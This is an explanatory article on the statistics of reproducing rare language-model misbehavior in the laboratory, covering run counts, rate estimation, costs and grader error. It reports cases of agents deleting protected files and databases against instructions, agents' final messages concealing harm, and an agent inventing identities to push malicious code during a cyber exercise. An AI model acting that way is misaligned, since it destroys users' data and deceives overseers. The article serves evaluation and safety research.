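# Statistical Design for Reproducing Rare Language-Model Misbehavior in the Laboratory

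## Field reports, runs and reproduction rates

Reproducing a language model's misbehavior means getting the model to repeat, under controlled conditions, something undesired that it did in ordinary use. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Other software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the output is complete. Many products now use such a model in an agent, a program in which the model chooses which tools to call, such as a command line or a mailbox, and receives the results. Agents can delete files and send payments, so one bad output can do lasting damage.

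A developer can study misbehavior that appears in nearly every attempt like any other software fault. Misbehavior that appears only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts is harder to study but still matters. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so a behavior that never appears in testing may still appear in use. A laboratory that wants to reproduce such a behavior has to decide how many times to run the model, on what inputs, and what it can conclude from the resulting count.

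### A running example

The numerical examples from here on use one invented case. A company uses an agent to tidy project folders. An engineer tells it to delete temporary files and to keep everything in a subfolder named "records". One morning she finds the records gone. She writes to the agent's developer that the agent deleted files she had told it to keep, and that this has happened once in about 500 runs of the job.

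In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt that incident and 95 others offline and ran current models on them. Their catalog also includes a case in which a user told a personal assistant only to suggest deletions. The assistant's software dropped that instruction when it compacted a long conversation, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails.

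*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) includes a similar laboratory case, in which a user asks for a five-file folder to be tidied and an overeager agent deletes the two pieces of trash along with an old file holding the only copy of the production credentials. The benchmark has 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs, or 15 per scenario on average. That is suitable for studying fairly common behavior, but a deletion with a one-in-500 chance per run would show up in 15 runs only about 3% of the time.

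### One run is one draw

A scenario is the fixed set of prompts, tools, files and environment state that the laboratory gives the model. A run is one execution of a model on one scenario, from the first input to the end of its output or actions. In the example, the scenario consists of the engineer's instruction, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the folder and the agent's tools. Two runs on this scenario can diverge early, perhaps because the agent lists the folder's contents in only one of them, and everything afterwards differs.

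A hit is a run that shows the target behavior under a criterion the laboratory fixed in advance. Here the criterion is that at least one file present in "records" at the start of the run is missing at the end. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether a run is a hit, and a short program that compares the two file lists is enough for this criterion. Grading from the agent's final message would be less reliable. Wang and colleagues found that this message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs of Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 harmful runs of GPT-5.6-luna.

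Behind the yes-or-no result of each run lies a number that nobody observes directly. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability and define it for a query x and a behavior B as

p(x) = Pr[B(o) = 1], where o is one output drawn from the model's distribution of outputs for x.

For agents, x is the whole scenario, so the elicitation probability is the probability that one run on a particular scenario is a hit. It is specific to the scenario, model version and settings, and can change if any of them changes.

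Suppose the elicitation probability in the engineer's case is 0.002, or one in 500. If the developer replays the job once, there is a 99.8% chance that nothing happens. If the engineer were mistaken and the agent never deleted protected files, that chance would be 100%. A clean replay is almost equally likely under both accounts, so it provides little evidence for choosing between them. A hit on the first replay would prove that the behavior exists but leave its rate very uncertain. The next section covers how many runs it would take to learn more.

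Failures that are far more common also repeat unreliably. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems and recorded 536 failures in 600 runs. They then reran each failed task from the start three times at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness by always choosing the most probable token. The same failure recurred in 67.97% of the reruns, and in all three reruns for 41.42% of the cases. If every case had the same 68% chance of recurring, only about 31% would have recurred all three times. The gap suggests that some of these failures recur almost every time and others rarely do. A later section covers why outputs vary even at temperature 0.

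### Three quantities that people call "the rate"

A reproduction rate is the share of laboratory runs that are hits, and it can be interpreted only alongside the scenarios and settings used. The field rate is how often the behavior occurs in real use. The table below continues the invented case. The laboratory has built the engineer's scenario and three scenario variants, and has run each 1,000 times. Scenario variants are different scenarios that test the same behavior. The last column gives the share of real tidying jobs that resemble each scenario.

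| Scenario | Runs | Hits | Rate on the scenario | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small folder, short session | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 80% |
| The engineer's folder and instruction | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 15% |
| Keep instruction stored in a settings file | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 4% |
| Long session, earlier conversation shortened | 1,000 | 28 | 2.8% | 1% |
| All four | 4,000 | 40 | 1.0% | 100% |

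If we treat these shares as exact for now, "the rate" has three correct values. It is one in 500 on the engineer's scenario and one in 100 averaged over the laboratory's set of scenarios. In use, it is the average of the four rates weighted by the last column, 0.15 × 0.2% + 0.04 × 1.0% + 0.01 × 2.8%, or about one in 1,000. The figure for the set depends on which scenarios the laboratory chose, and would be 0.4% without the long-session scenario. The figure for use depends on the shares in the last column, which a laboratory can seldom get from its own data.

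Large differences between scenarios are realistic. In Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents, differences between the rebuilds explained 75% of the variance in the rate of harm, and differences between the five models explained only 2%. In 18 of the 108 rebuilds, all five models caused harm at least once, and in 51 none did. Two commercial coding agents caused the harm in every run of one rebuild, in which an agent copies photo placeholders and then deletes the originals. An incident that looks like a rare slip to its victim may therefore be nearly certain in an unusual scenario. The engineer would have sent the same report if one tidying job in 500 had some feature that made deletion certain.

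### What a field report contains and lacks

A field report usually describes the outcome, such as which files disappeared, along with what the user had asked for and perhaps a screenshot. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what else an investigator would need and sorts causes into three groups. System factors arise in development and include the training data, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the code that passes text and commands between model and tools). Contextual factors are the task, tools and information that the agent encounters in use. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, decides or acts, and the term does not imply a human-like mind.

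The framework yields competing explanations for the deleted records. In a long conversation, the scaffolding may have cut the instruction to keep them, the protected files may have had names that looked temporary, or the agent may have read the instruction and misapplied it. Testing each explanation requires a different laboratory scenario.

To decide among such explanations, Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds of record:

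- Activity logs, meaning the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component: system prompt, user prompts, outside text, reasoning traces and actions, with timestamps.
- System documentation and access, including the exact model and system version and the temperature and random seeds, which serve mainly to reconstruct the event.
- Tool information, including each tool's version, its errors, and its state before, during and after the agent used it.

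Public incident databases, which draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, contain none of this. Developers may keep it only briefly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. If an engineer discovers her loss after two months, the run may be unrecoverable.

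Even this careful list of 18 kinds of information omits the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. The framework is meant to explain a single event, which doesn't require that number, but a rate can't be calculated without it. The invented report is unusual in giving a figure, "about 500", and even that is the engineer's estimate.

Wang and colleagues found that reports seldom include the model version, the system prompt, the agent software, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful step. In 51 of the 108 rebuilds, the five models at first reproduced none of the harm, and 11 of those rebuilds turned out to need a product detail missing from the report. The researchers also had another model rebuild 11 incidents from the same records without seeing the first versions. The two sets had similar overall rates of harm, 11 of 30 runs and 11 of 33, but in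 only 6 of the 11 cases did they match on whether the incident repeated. Two competent rebuilds of the same report can be different scenarios, which is one reason a single rebuild proves little.

Software developers face the same difficulty with ordinary bug reports. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, examined 255 reports of faults that appear only when a model gives a particular response. Whether the fault occurs depends on that response, the length of the preceding text and the state of the user's workspace. The researchers recommend that developers tell users to record and share this context.

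### How selection inflates the apparent frequency

The developer knows about the deleted records because the deletion happened, but users whose agents behaved well had no reason to write in. This selection effect makes the misbehavior look more frequent than it is, sometimes by a large margin.

If 10,000 teams each run the tidying job 500 times, and every run has a true one-in-50,000 chance of a wrongful deletion, the 5 million runs will produce about 100 wrongful deletions. Roughly 1% of the teams will see one, and nearly all of those teams can truthfully report a deletion "once in about 500 runs". That rate is 100 times too high because it leaves out the runs of the roughly 9,900 teams that saw none.

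Counting many reports instead of one does not remove the problem. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count of incidents mixes how readily people notice and report an event, how much they use the system, and how often harm occurs per use. They propose that an analyst first state who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts and over what period. In the running example, the analyst would ask in how many tidying runs per month the agent deletes a file, among runs in which the user has named that file as one to keep, because "How often does the agent delete things?" has no determinate answer.

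*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 487 public records, of which 184 (38%) involved real harm. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 events observed in use, but in only 5 of the 285 disclosed vulnerabilities and research demonstrations. The 38% therefore mostly reflects the mix of record types in the catalog. Kumar and colleagues do not estimate failure rates from it because they have no count of the deployments behind the records, and they cite NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system as a precedent for not doing so.

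Reports can also be biased in the other direction, because some failures go unnoticed. In 108 of the 255 faults that Chen and colleagues studied, the agent appeared to work normally and the user got no warning that the result was wrong. If nobody opens "records" for a year, nobody reports the deletion during that time. The total number of reports can then understate the number of hits, while each reporter still overstates the chance per run. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel, so the running example uses "one in 500" as a value for planning an experiment, not as a measurement of the agent.

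### Four claims a reproduction can aim at

A laboratory that tries to reproduce the deletion may want to support any of four claims:

1. The behavior can occur. One verified hit is enough, provided that the scenario is a fair version of the reported one.
2. The behavior occurs at rate p on this scenario. The laboratory has to make many runs on the engineer's folder, with the settings held fixed, and report how precisely the resulting share pins down p.
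3. The behavior occurs at rate p across scenarios of this kind. The laboratory has to say what the kind is, build many examples of it, and allow for the fact that repeated runs on one scenario resemble each other.
4. The behavior occurs at rate p in use. The laboratory also needs to know how often each sort of scenario arises in practice, or needs data from use itself. How well laboratory rates track field rates is an empirical question.

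Wang and colleagues reproduced the reported harm in 89% of their rebuilds, counting a rebuild as reproduced if at least one run of one model caused the harm. The 89% is therefore the share of rebuilds in which the harm was shown to be possible. It includes 23 rebuilds that only older or weaker models reproduced and 16 that needed further rounds of work. They also report harm in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, which is a rate across the set of rebuilt scenarios, mostly with three runs each. Neither figure is an estimate of how often agents cause such harm in daily use. Wang and colleagues started from publicly reported incidents, and they warn that their catalog probably over-represents events that people write about.

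A laboratory should allocate its runs according to the claim it wants to make. If it has 4,000 runs and wants the rate on the engineer's scenario, it should make all of them on her folder. If it wants the rate across tidying jobs, it would learn more from ten runs on each of 400 different folders, though it would learn very little about hers.

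## How many runs a rare behavior requires

The number of runs a laboratory needs depends on whether it wants to see a rare behavior, measure how often it happens, or find out whether a change to the agent has made it rarer. Suppose every run uses the same scenario, and the agent deletes files from an engineer's folder in about one run in 500. About 1,500 runs are usually enough to see a deletion. Measuring the rate precisely, or showing that a change has halved it, takes tens of thousands of runs.

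The calculations below assume that every run uses the same scenario and settings, so that each has the same elicitation probability p, and that the runs are independent. They also assume that the laboratory fixes the number of runs, n, before it starts and that the grader makes no mistakes. Later sections drop these assumptions.

### Seeing the behavior at least once

A single run misses the behavior with probability 1 − p. Because the runs are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so

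P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

At a rate of one in 500, 500 runs give a 63% chance of a hit. To find the number that gives 95%, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

The table gives the result for four rates, with other chances of success for comparison.

| True rate | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for 80% | Runs for 95% | Runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
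| 1 in 100 | 69 | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 500 | 347 | 804 | 1,497 | 2,301 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 16,094 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the values in the 95% column are roughly 3/p. A behavior ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as many runs. The "rule of three" for reporting a series with no hits, which a later section covers, uses the same approximation.

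A single hit gives the laboratory only one transcript to study. If the behavior appears in one run in 500 on average, a 95% chance of at least two hits requires about 2,400 runs. The same chance of at least five hits requires about 4,600 runs, and of at least ten, about 7,900.

Common practice in safety testing falls far short of these numbers. With three runs per prompt, a behavior that occurs in 20% of runs goes unseen about half the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) used three runs and found no failure in 81.7% of its prompt-model pairs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three samples per prompt, but its goal is for the most common verdict on a prompt to agree with the verdict from 20 samples. A behavior that occurs once in 500 runs would almost never affect the most common verdict.

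Further sampling does reveal failures that a few runs miss. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), 4,923 prompts were still unresolved after five runs each, and 790 of them (16%) failed at least once when the researchers continued to 150 runs. For Gemma 3n E4B, deeper sampling raised the number of prompts known to fail from 84 to 290, while the overall share of unsafe responses stayed at 0.63%.

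The same formula shows which rates a series of runs with no failures can rule out. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation that found no deliberate misgrading in 2,800 runs of a model trained against scheming. If all those runs had the same elicitation probability, a one-in-1,000 behavior would have had a 6% chance of going unseen, and a one-in-10,000 behavior a 76% chance.

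### Measuring the rate

The natural estimate of p is the number of hits divided by n. Its standard error, the typical size of the gap between the estimate and the true value, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the error relative to the rate itself:

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

Since np is the expected number of hits, precision depends almost entirely on how many hits the laboratory collects, and more runs help only by producing more hits.

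| Expected hits | Relative standard error | Runs at 1 in 500 | Runs at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| 25 | 20% | 12,500 | 250,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 400 | 5% | 200,000 | 4,000,000 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. With a few dozen hits or more, a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, so even with 100 hits, the estimated rate is uncertain by about 20% of its value in either direction. A later section covers interval methods for smaller counts.

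An experiment designed only to observe the behavior gives a poor estimate of its rate. If the behavior occurs in one run in 500, an experiment with 1,497 runs will produce three hits on average, and the estimated rate will have a relative standard error of 58%. About 92% of such experiments would end with one to six hits, so the laboratory would report a rate anywhere from one in 1,497 to one in 250.

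Some published measurements have enough hits. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, in which a monitor for deception flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. That is about 170 hits, which gives a relative error of roughly 8% if the responses are independent. In their own work, they counted how often a small open model, Qwen3-8B, wrote working code that failed a benchmark's security test at two stages of a security fine-tune (further training on secure examples). They found 5 failures in 50,000 runs at one stage and 8 in 100,000 at the next, with relative errors of about 45% and 35%. In all 13 cases, the code read its input file safely but did not catch the error that a malicious file raised, so the counts measure failed tests, not proven vulnerabilities. Direct counting becomes impractical at still lower rates. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative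 Unalignment* (2026) estimates that measuring a rate of one in a billion to 10% precision would take about 100 billion runs. A later section covers methods that sample where the behavior is more likely and then correct for the resulting bias.

### Telling two rates apart

Now suppose the developer rewrites the system prompt to stop the deletions and wants to know whether it worked. The laboratory makes n runs with the old prompt, whose true rate is p₁, and n with the new one, whose true rate is p₂. Each set of runs is an arm of the experiment. The difference between the two observed rates has the standard error

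SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

The usual test declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 SE, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time when the two rates are equal. The laboratory also wants a good chance of passing the test if a true difference δ = p₁ − p₂ exists. This chance is the power of the test, and 80% is a common choice. The observed gap varies around δ with standard error SE, and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. The test therefore has 80% power when δ = 1.96 SE + 0.84 SE = 2.80 SE. Substituting for SE and solving for n gives

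n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² runs per arm,

where 7.85 is 2.80 squared before rounding. For one in 1,000 against one in 2,000, the bracket is 0.001499 and the squared difference is 0.00000025, so each arm needs about 47,000 runs and the experiment about 94,000. The laboratory would then expect 47 hits in one arm and 24 in the other.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general sample-size formula for comparing two models on a set of questions. It has an extra variance term because the gap between the models varies by question, and this term is zero when every run uses the same scenario. In the paper's worked example, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions. Rare behaviors require far more because the differences that matter are fractions of a percentage point.

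For rare behaviors, the expected number of hits needed depends only on the ratio of the two rates. The next table shows what the developer would need for several possible effects of the new prompt.

| Effect of the new prompt | Expected hits, old and new | Runs per arm if the old rate is 1 in 500 | If it is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate falls by a fifth | 353 and 282 | 176,000 | 353,000 |
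| Rate halves | 47 and 24 | 23,500 | 47,000 |
| Rate falls tenfold | 11 and 1 | 5,300 | 10,600 |
| Behavior disappears | 8 and 0 | 3,900 | 7,800 |

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is rough when one arm has very few hits. An exact calculation for the last row gives almost the same answer. If one arm has no hits, the other needs at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and an arm has an 80% chance of at least six hits when its expected number is 7.9.

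Testing only the new prompt and stopping after 1,497 clean runs would leave the size of any improvement uncertain. A clean series this long would have only a 5% chance of occurring if the rate were still one in 500, but a 22% chance if the new prompt had halved the rate. Concluding that the rate has fallen also requires knowing the old rate, which the laboratory hasn't measured.

The formula also gives the smallest reduction in the rate that a fixed number of runs can detect. With 5,000 runs per arm and an old rate of one in 500, the test has 80% power only if the new rate is about one in 6,000 or lower. A fix that prevented three-quarters of the deletions could therefore still produce a null result.

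The number of runs needed to detect a given relative increase in a behavior's rate, such as a doubling, grows roughly in proportion to the behavior's rarity. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives an example in which detecting a rise from a baseline rate of 5%, treated as known, to 10% takes about 185 items. The same formula gives about 20,000 items for a rise from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000.

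Reichherzer and colleagues faced this problem with a model that had to complete one line of code comparing two secret tokens. The secure answer takes the same time whatever the tokens contain. A plain equality test counts as a failure because its running time can leak information. The researchers fine-tuned the model to write the secure answer and wanted to know whether failures had become rarer. Two thousand runs of each model typically produced no failures, which sets an upper limit on both rates but doesn't show which is lower. Separating the two rates took a few hundred thousand runs in total. The two stages of fine-tuning described earlier, with 5 failures in 50,000 runs and 8 in 100,000, would be even harder to tell apart, requiring about 3.5 million runs of each if their true rates equaled the observed ones.

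### Planning when the rate is only a guess

The figure of 1,497 runs assumes that the true rate is one in 500, but the laboratory has only the engineer's report of one deletion in about 500 jobs. Many different rates could have produced that result.

If a behavior is reported once in 500 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for its rate p is about 0.005% to 1.1%, or one in 20,000 to one in 90. The lower limit is the rate at which one or more hits in 500 runs would have a 2.5% chance, so 1 − (1 − p)^500 = 0.025. The upper limit is the rate at which one hit or none would have a 2.5% chance, so (1 − p)^500 + 500p(1 − p)^499 = 0.025. A 95% chance of reproducing the behavior at least once takes about 270 runs at the upper limit and about 59,000 at the lower limit.

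A single planning figure has to average over these possibilities, which requires a weight for each. A standard way to get weights is to begin with a prior, a distribution over rates that represents what one believed before the data, and to multiply it by the probability of the data at each rate. The Jeffreys prior, proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), is a common choice when there is little prior information. Multiplying it by p(1 − p)^499, the factor for one hit in 500 runs, gives weights close to √p × e^(−500p) when p is small. At a given p, n further runs all miss with probability close to e^(−np). The average chance of seeing nothing is then

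P(no hit in n runs) = ∫ √p e^(−(500 + n)p) dp / ∫ √p e^(−500p) dp = (500 / (500 + n))^1.5.

When the rate is uncertain, the chance of no hits in n runs is (500/(500 + n))^1.5. With n = 1,497, this is 0.125, so the chance of at least one hit is about 87%, compared with 95% if the rate is known to be 1 in 500. A 95% chance requires about 3,200 runs, and a 99% chance requires about 10,300, compared with 2,301 when the rate is known.

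Uncertainty about the rate lowers the chance of a hit because low rates reduce it more than high rates raise it. The weights put about 8% on rates below one in 2,000, where 1,497 runs have at most a 53% chance of a hit. At one in 500 the chance is already 95%, so higher rates can add at most 5 percentage points.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the prior. With a uniform prior, which gives every rate between 0 and 1 equal weight, a 95% chance of another hit takes about 1,700 runs. With a prior that gives equal weight to each tenfold range of rates (1% to 0.1%, 0.1% to 0.01% and so on), it takes about 9,500. The second prior may be closer to what people believe about rare behaviors, whose rates could fall anywhere across several orders of magnitude. One hit is too little data to choose between these priors, and 3,200 runs is a middle figure.

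All of these figures depend on the engineer's 500 jobs being an ordinary sample. If the laboratory heard about them only because one went wrong, the true rate may be far lower. In the previous section's example, the rate was one in 50,000. At that rate, 1,497 runs would have a 3% chance of a hit, and a 95% chance would take about 150,000 runs.

A developer who distrusts the report can instead plan around the lowest rate that would still matter. If the agent does enough jobs that one deletion in 10,000 is unacceptable, the first table gives 29,956 runs. If none of those runs produces a deletion, the developer can state that a rate of one in 10,000 or higher would have produced one at least 95% of the time.

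### Empty cells in an experiment on rare events

A study that doesn't do this arithmetic beforehand can mistake a shortage of runs for a finding. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, reports a case from his own experiment. Three small open models each repeated a simple task that involved calling a tool, and the experimental software made the call fail at a chosen rate. Mao tested whether a model's explanation of a failure changes as failures become rarer. He expected explanations to grow longer at first and then collapse once failures were very rare. The rare event was a fault injected into the tool, not misbehavior by the model, but the counting problem is the same.

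The experiment covered eight failure rates, from one in 5 to one in 10,000, under 30 combinations of model and other conditions, for a total of 240 cells. Each cell at the six lowest rates had 50 trials, where a trial is one round of the task. At one in 1,000, one in 2,000 and one in 10,000, the expected numbers of failures per cell were 0.05, 0.025 and 0.005. No failures occurred in any of the 90 cells at these three rates.

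In the first analysis, which pooled the conditions, the empty cells looked like the collapse that Mao had predicted. He calls this an empty-tail artifact. The rarest conditions in a study can produce no events simply because the sample is too small, and the average curve then looks as if the effect had vanished. The chance of seeing no failures in a cell of 50 runs is (1 − p)^50, which is about 95%, 97.5% and 99.5% at failure rates of 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%. Mao concludes that researchers should routinely check the number of events in each cell at the rarest rates and not rely on the aggregate curve.

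The chance that all 90 cells would be empty depends on whether the trials were independent. If all 4,500 were, the expected number of failures was about 2.4 and the chance of seeing none was only 9%. But Mao used one random seed (the number that determines a sequence of random draws) for all the cells at a given rate. If the 30 cells at each rate therefore shared a single schedule of failures, the 90 cells amounted to only three independent sequences of 50 trials, and the chance of seeing no failures was 92%. In that case, adding more cells at the same rates would not have made a failure more likely.

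Mao estimated that reaching the lowest rate by chance would take tens of thousands of trials per cell, too many for his laptop, so he wrote a second version of the software that forced exactly one failure in each empty cell and filled in most of the preceding successes with template text. With those data, when models had to explain each failure at once, average explanation length peaked at 28.4 words at a rate of one in 20, then leveled off at 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. The collapse disappeared, but the remaining rise and plateau were too noisy to distinguish statistically from a flat line. Mao could force failures because his own software caused them. A laboratory studying a model's own misbehavior usually cannot do this, so it must make enough runs or use the indirect methods described later.

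### What the runs cost

Whether a laboratory can afford this many runs depends mostly on how long each run is. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that a coding agent's run uses on average about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, because the agent sends its growing history back to the model at each step. At the GPT-5 prices they list ($1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens), a chat with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs about 0.6 cents.

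For agents, *ReproBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce software vulnerabilities, reports an average of 3.2 million tokens and $0.89 per run over 369 runs. Two of its models were free, which lowers the average, and the most expensive model cost $1.92 per run. *AlphaLab* (2026), a system in which several agents carry out research projects, had much longer runs, with each of five repeats using 74 to 97 million input tokens and costing about $50 to $70. The table multiplies these figures by the run counts above, using $60 per run for *AlphaLab*.

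| Aim | Runs | Short chats | Agent runs at $0.89 | Very long runs at $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a 1-in-500 behavior, 95% chance, rate known | 1,497 | $9 | $1,300 | $90,000 |
| The same, after one hit in 500 (Jeffreys prior) | 3,200 | $20 | $2,800 | $190,000 |
| Measure a 1-in-500 rate to 10% | 50,000 | $310 | $45,000 | $3 million |
| Tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, both arms | 94,000 | $590 | $84,000 | $5.6 million |

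For short chats, cost hardly limits any of these aims. For an agent like the engineer's, seeing the deletion costs about as much as a laptop, while showing that a fix has halved a one-in-1,000 rate costs as much as a salary. These prices are for particular models at particular dates and cover only model usage. Setting up the folder afresh for each run and grading the results cost extra.

Budgets also need a margin, because the cost of a run varies even on the same task. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding problems, and on average the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Time can also limit the number of runs. The *ReproBench* runs took about 14 minutes each, so 1,497 of them in sequence would take 15 days, and a laboratory would need to run many in parallel.

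## Deciding which runs count, and correcting for grader error

The run counts in the previous section depend on the definition of a hit. In the running example, 40 of the laboratory's 4,000 runs counted as hits because at least one protected file went missing. Suppose someone reads the logs of all 4,000 runs and finds that the agent emptied the whole folder in 12 of the 40 hits, as in the engineer's report, and deleted only some of the files in the other 28. In another 24 runs, the agent issued a command to delete a protected file, but the command failed because another program had the file open or the agent's software blocked it.

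| What counts as a hit | Hits in 4,000 runs | Rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat: the agent empties "records" | 12 | 0.3% | about 1,000 |
| Same kind of action: it deletes at least one file there | 40 | 1.0% | about 300 |
| Any attempt, including blocked ones | 64 | 1.6% | about 190 |

A developer who doubts the engineer's story will care most about exact repeats, while one who wants to know what users could lose will count every deletion. Blocked attempts matter to a developer who plans to use the same model in a product without the block. The definition of an exact repeat has to allow some variation, because two agent runs seldom issue the same commands in the same order, and requiring identical transcripts would push the rate toward zero.

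The criterion also has to settle borderline cases. If the agent moves a file to another folder, the program that compares the two file lists counts it as missing. If the agent empties a file, its name stays on the list, so the program does not count the loss.

The laboratory should write all this down before the runs it intends to count. If it chooses a definition after seeing the table, it can use the same data to report a rate anywhere from one in 333 to one in 63, and it will be tempted to pick the one that suits it. A criterion written around a few striking transcripts has a related problem, because those transcripts are certain to be hits. The usual solution is to write the criterion from exploratory runs and estimate the rate from new ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues froze their grader prompts before measuring.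 They corrected one comparison after seeing the results, so they no longer call it confirmatory.

The grader must apply the laboratory's written criterion. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) studied model graders for answers based on source documents. Its reference label recorded whether an answer had adopted one particular false claim, but the grader looked for any error. The researchers reviewed 25 flags that counted as false alarms under the label and found no clear false alarms: 22 correctly detected some other error, 2 came from mistakes in the label, and 1 was unclear.

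### Counting runs and counting actions

An agent can misbehave several times in one run, so a count of actions and a count of runs can differ widely. *Incident Report* (August 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise on seven models. The institute had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code into a public software project.

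Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. There were 19 such actions, an average of 0.16 per run, but this is not the probability that a run contains one, because some runs contained several. The rate also varied widely between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

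Even the ten runs are not independent observations. AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and that most arose from one sustained line of activity by one agent. That agent's public messages and leftover accounts also helped later agents, so one run affected others. The formulas in the previous section assume that runs are independent.

The criterion for counting a run matters as much as the unit. AISI counted attempts, and its investigation found no real-world harm, so a count of harmful runs would be 0 in 122. Its web account describes all ten runs as targeting real people and organisations. The technical report, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, describes 19 instances "including cases that targeted real people and organisations", which makes that claim for only some of them.

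Anthropic's own review in the same period found three incidents in 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). That rate, about one in 47,000, is not comparable to AISI's 8.2%. Anthropic's three incidents were successful intrusions into real organizations, possible only because a misconfiguration had opened a supposedly sealed environment, and the denominator presumably includes many runs in which the agent had no internet access.

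### What an imperfect grader does to a rare rate

The program that compares file lists makes almost no mistakes, but it needs both lists. Suppose the laboratory instead obtains the logs of 100,000 tidying jobs from ordinary use, for which nobody saved the lists. It has a language model read each log and flag those in which the agent deleted a protected file. Two numbers describe such a grader:

- Sensitivity, s, is the probability that the grader flags a run that is a hit.
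- The false-positive rate, f, is the probability that it flags a run that is not a hit. Many papers give the specificity instead, which is 1 − f.

If the true rate is p, the grader flags a share of runs equal to

a = s·p + f·(1 − p),

which is the apparent rate. With a true rate of one in 1,000, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the apparent rate is 0.0009 + 0.0050, or about 0.59%. That is nearly six times the true rate. The expected counts show where the excess comes from.

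| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No deletion | 500 | 99,400 | 99,900 |
| Total | 590 | 99,410 | 100,000 |

Of the 590 flags, 500 are false, or about 85%. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to find the share of positive test results that are true, as in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. The grader is correct in 99.5% of runs, but a grader that never flagged anything would be correct in 99.9%. The same grader would work well on a common behavior, because if the behavior occurred in 20% of runs, only about 2% of the flags would be false.

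Missed hits distort the estimated rate much less than false positives do. A grader that misses a tenth of the hits understates the rate by a tenth, however rare the behavior, but the relative error from false positives grows as the behavior becomes rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest that estimates how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. They calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. They therefore tune the grader's prompt to minimize false positives while keeping sensitivity at or above a set minimum.

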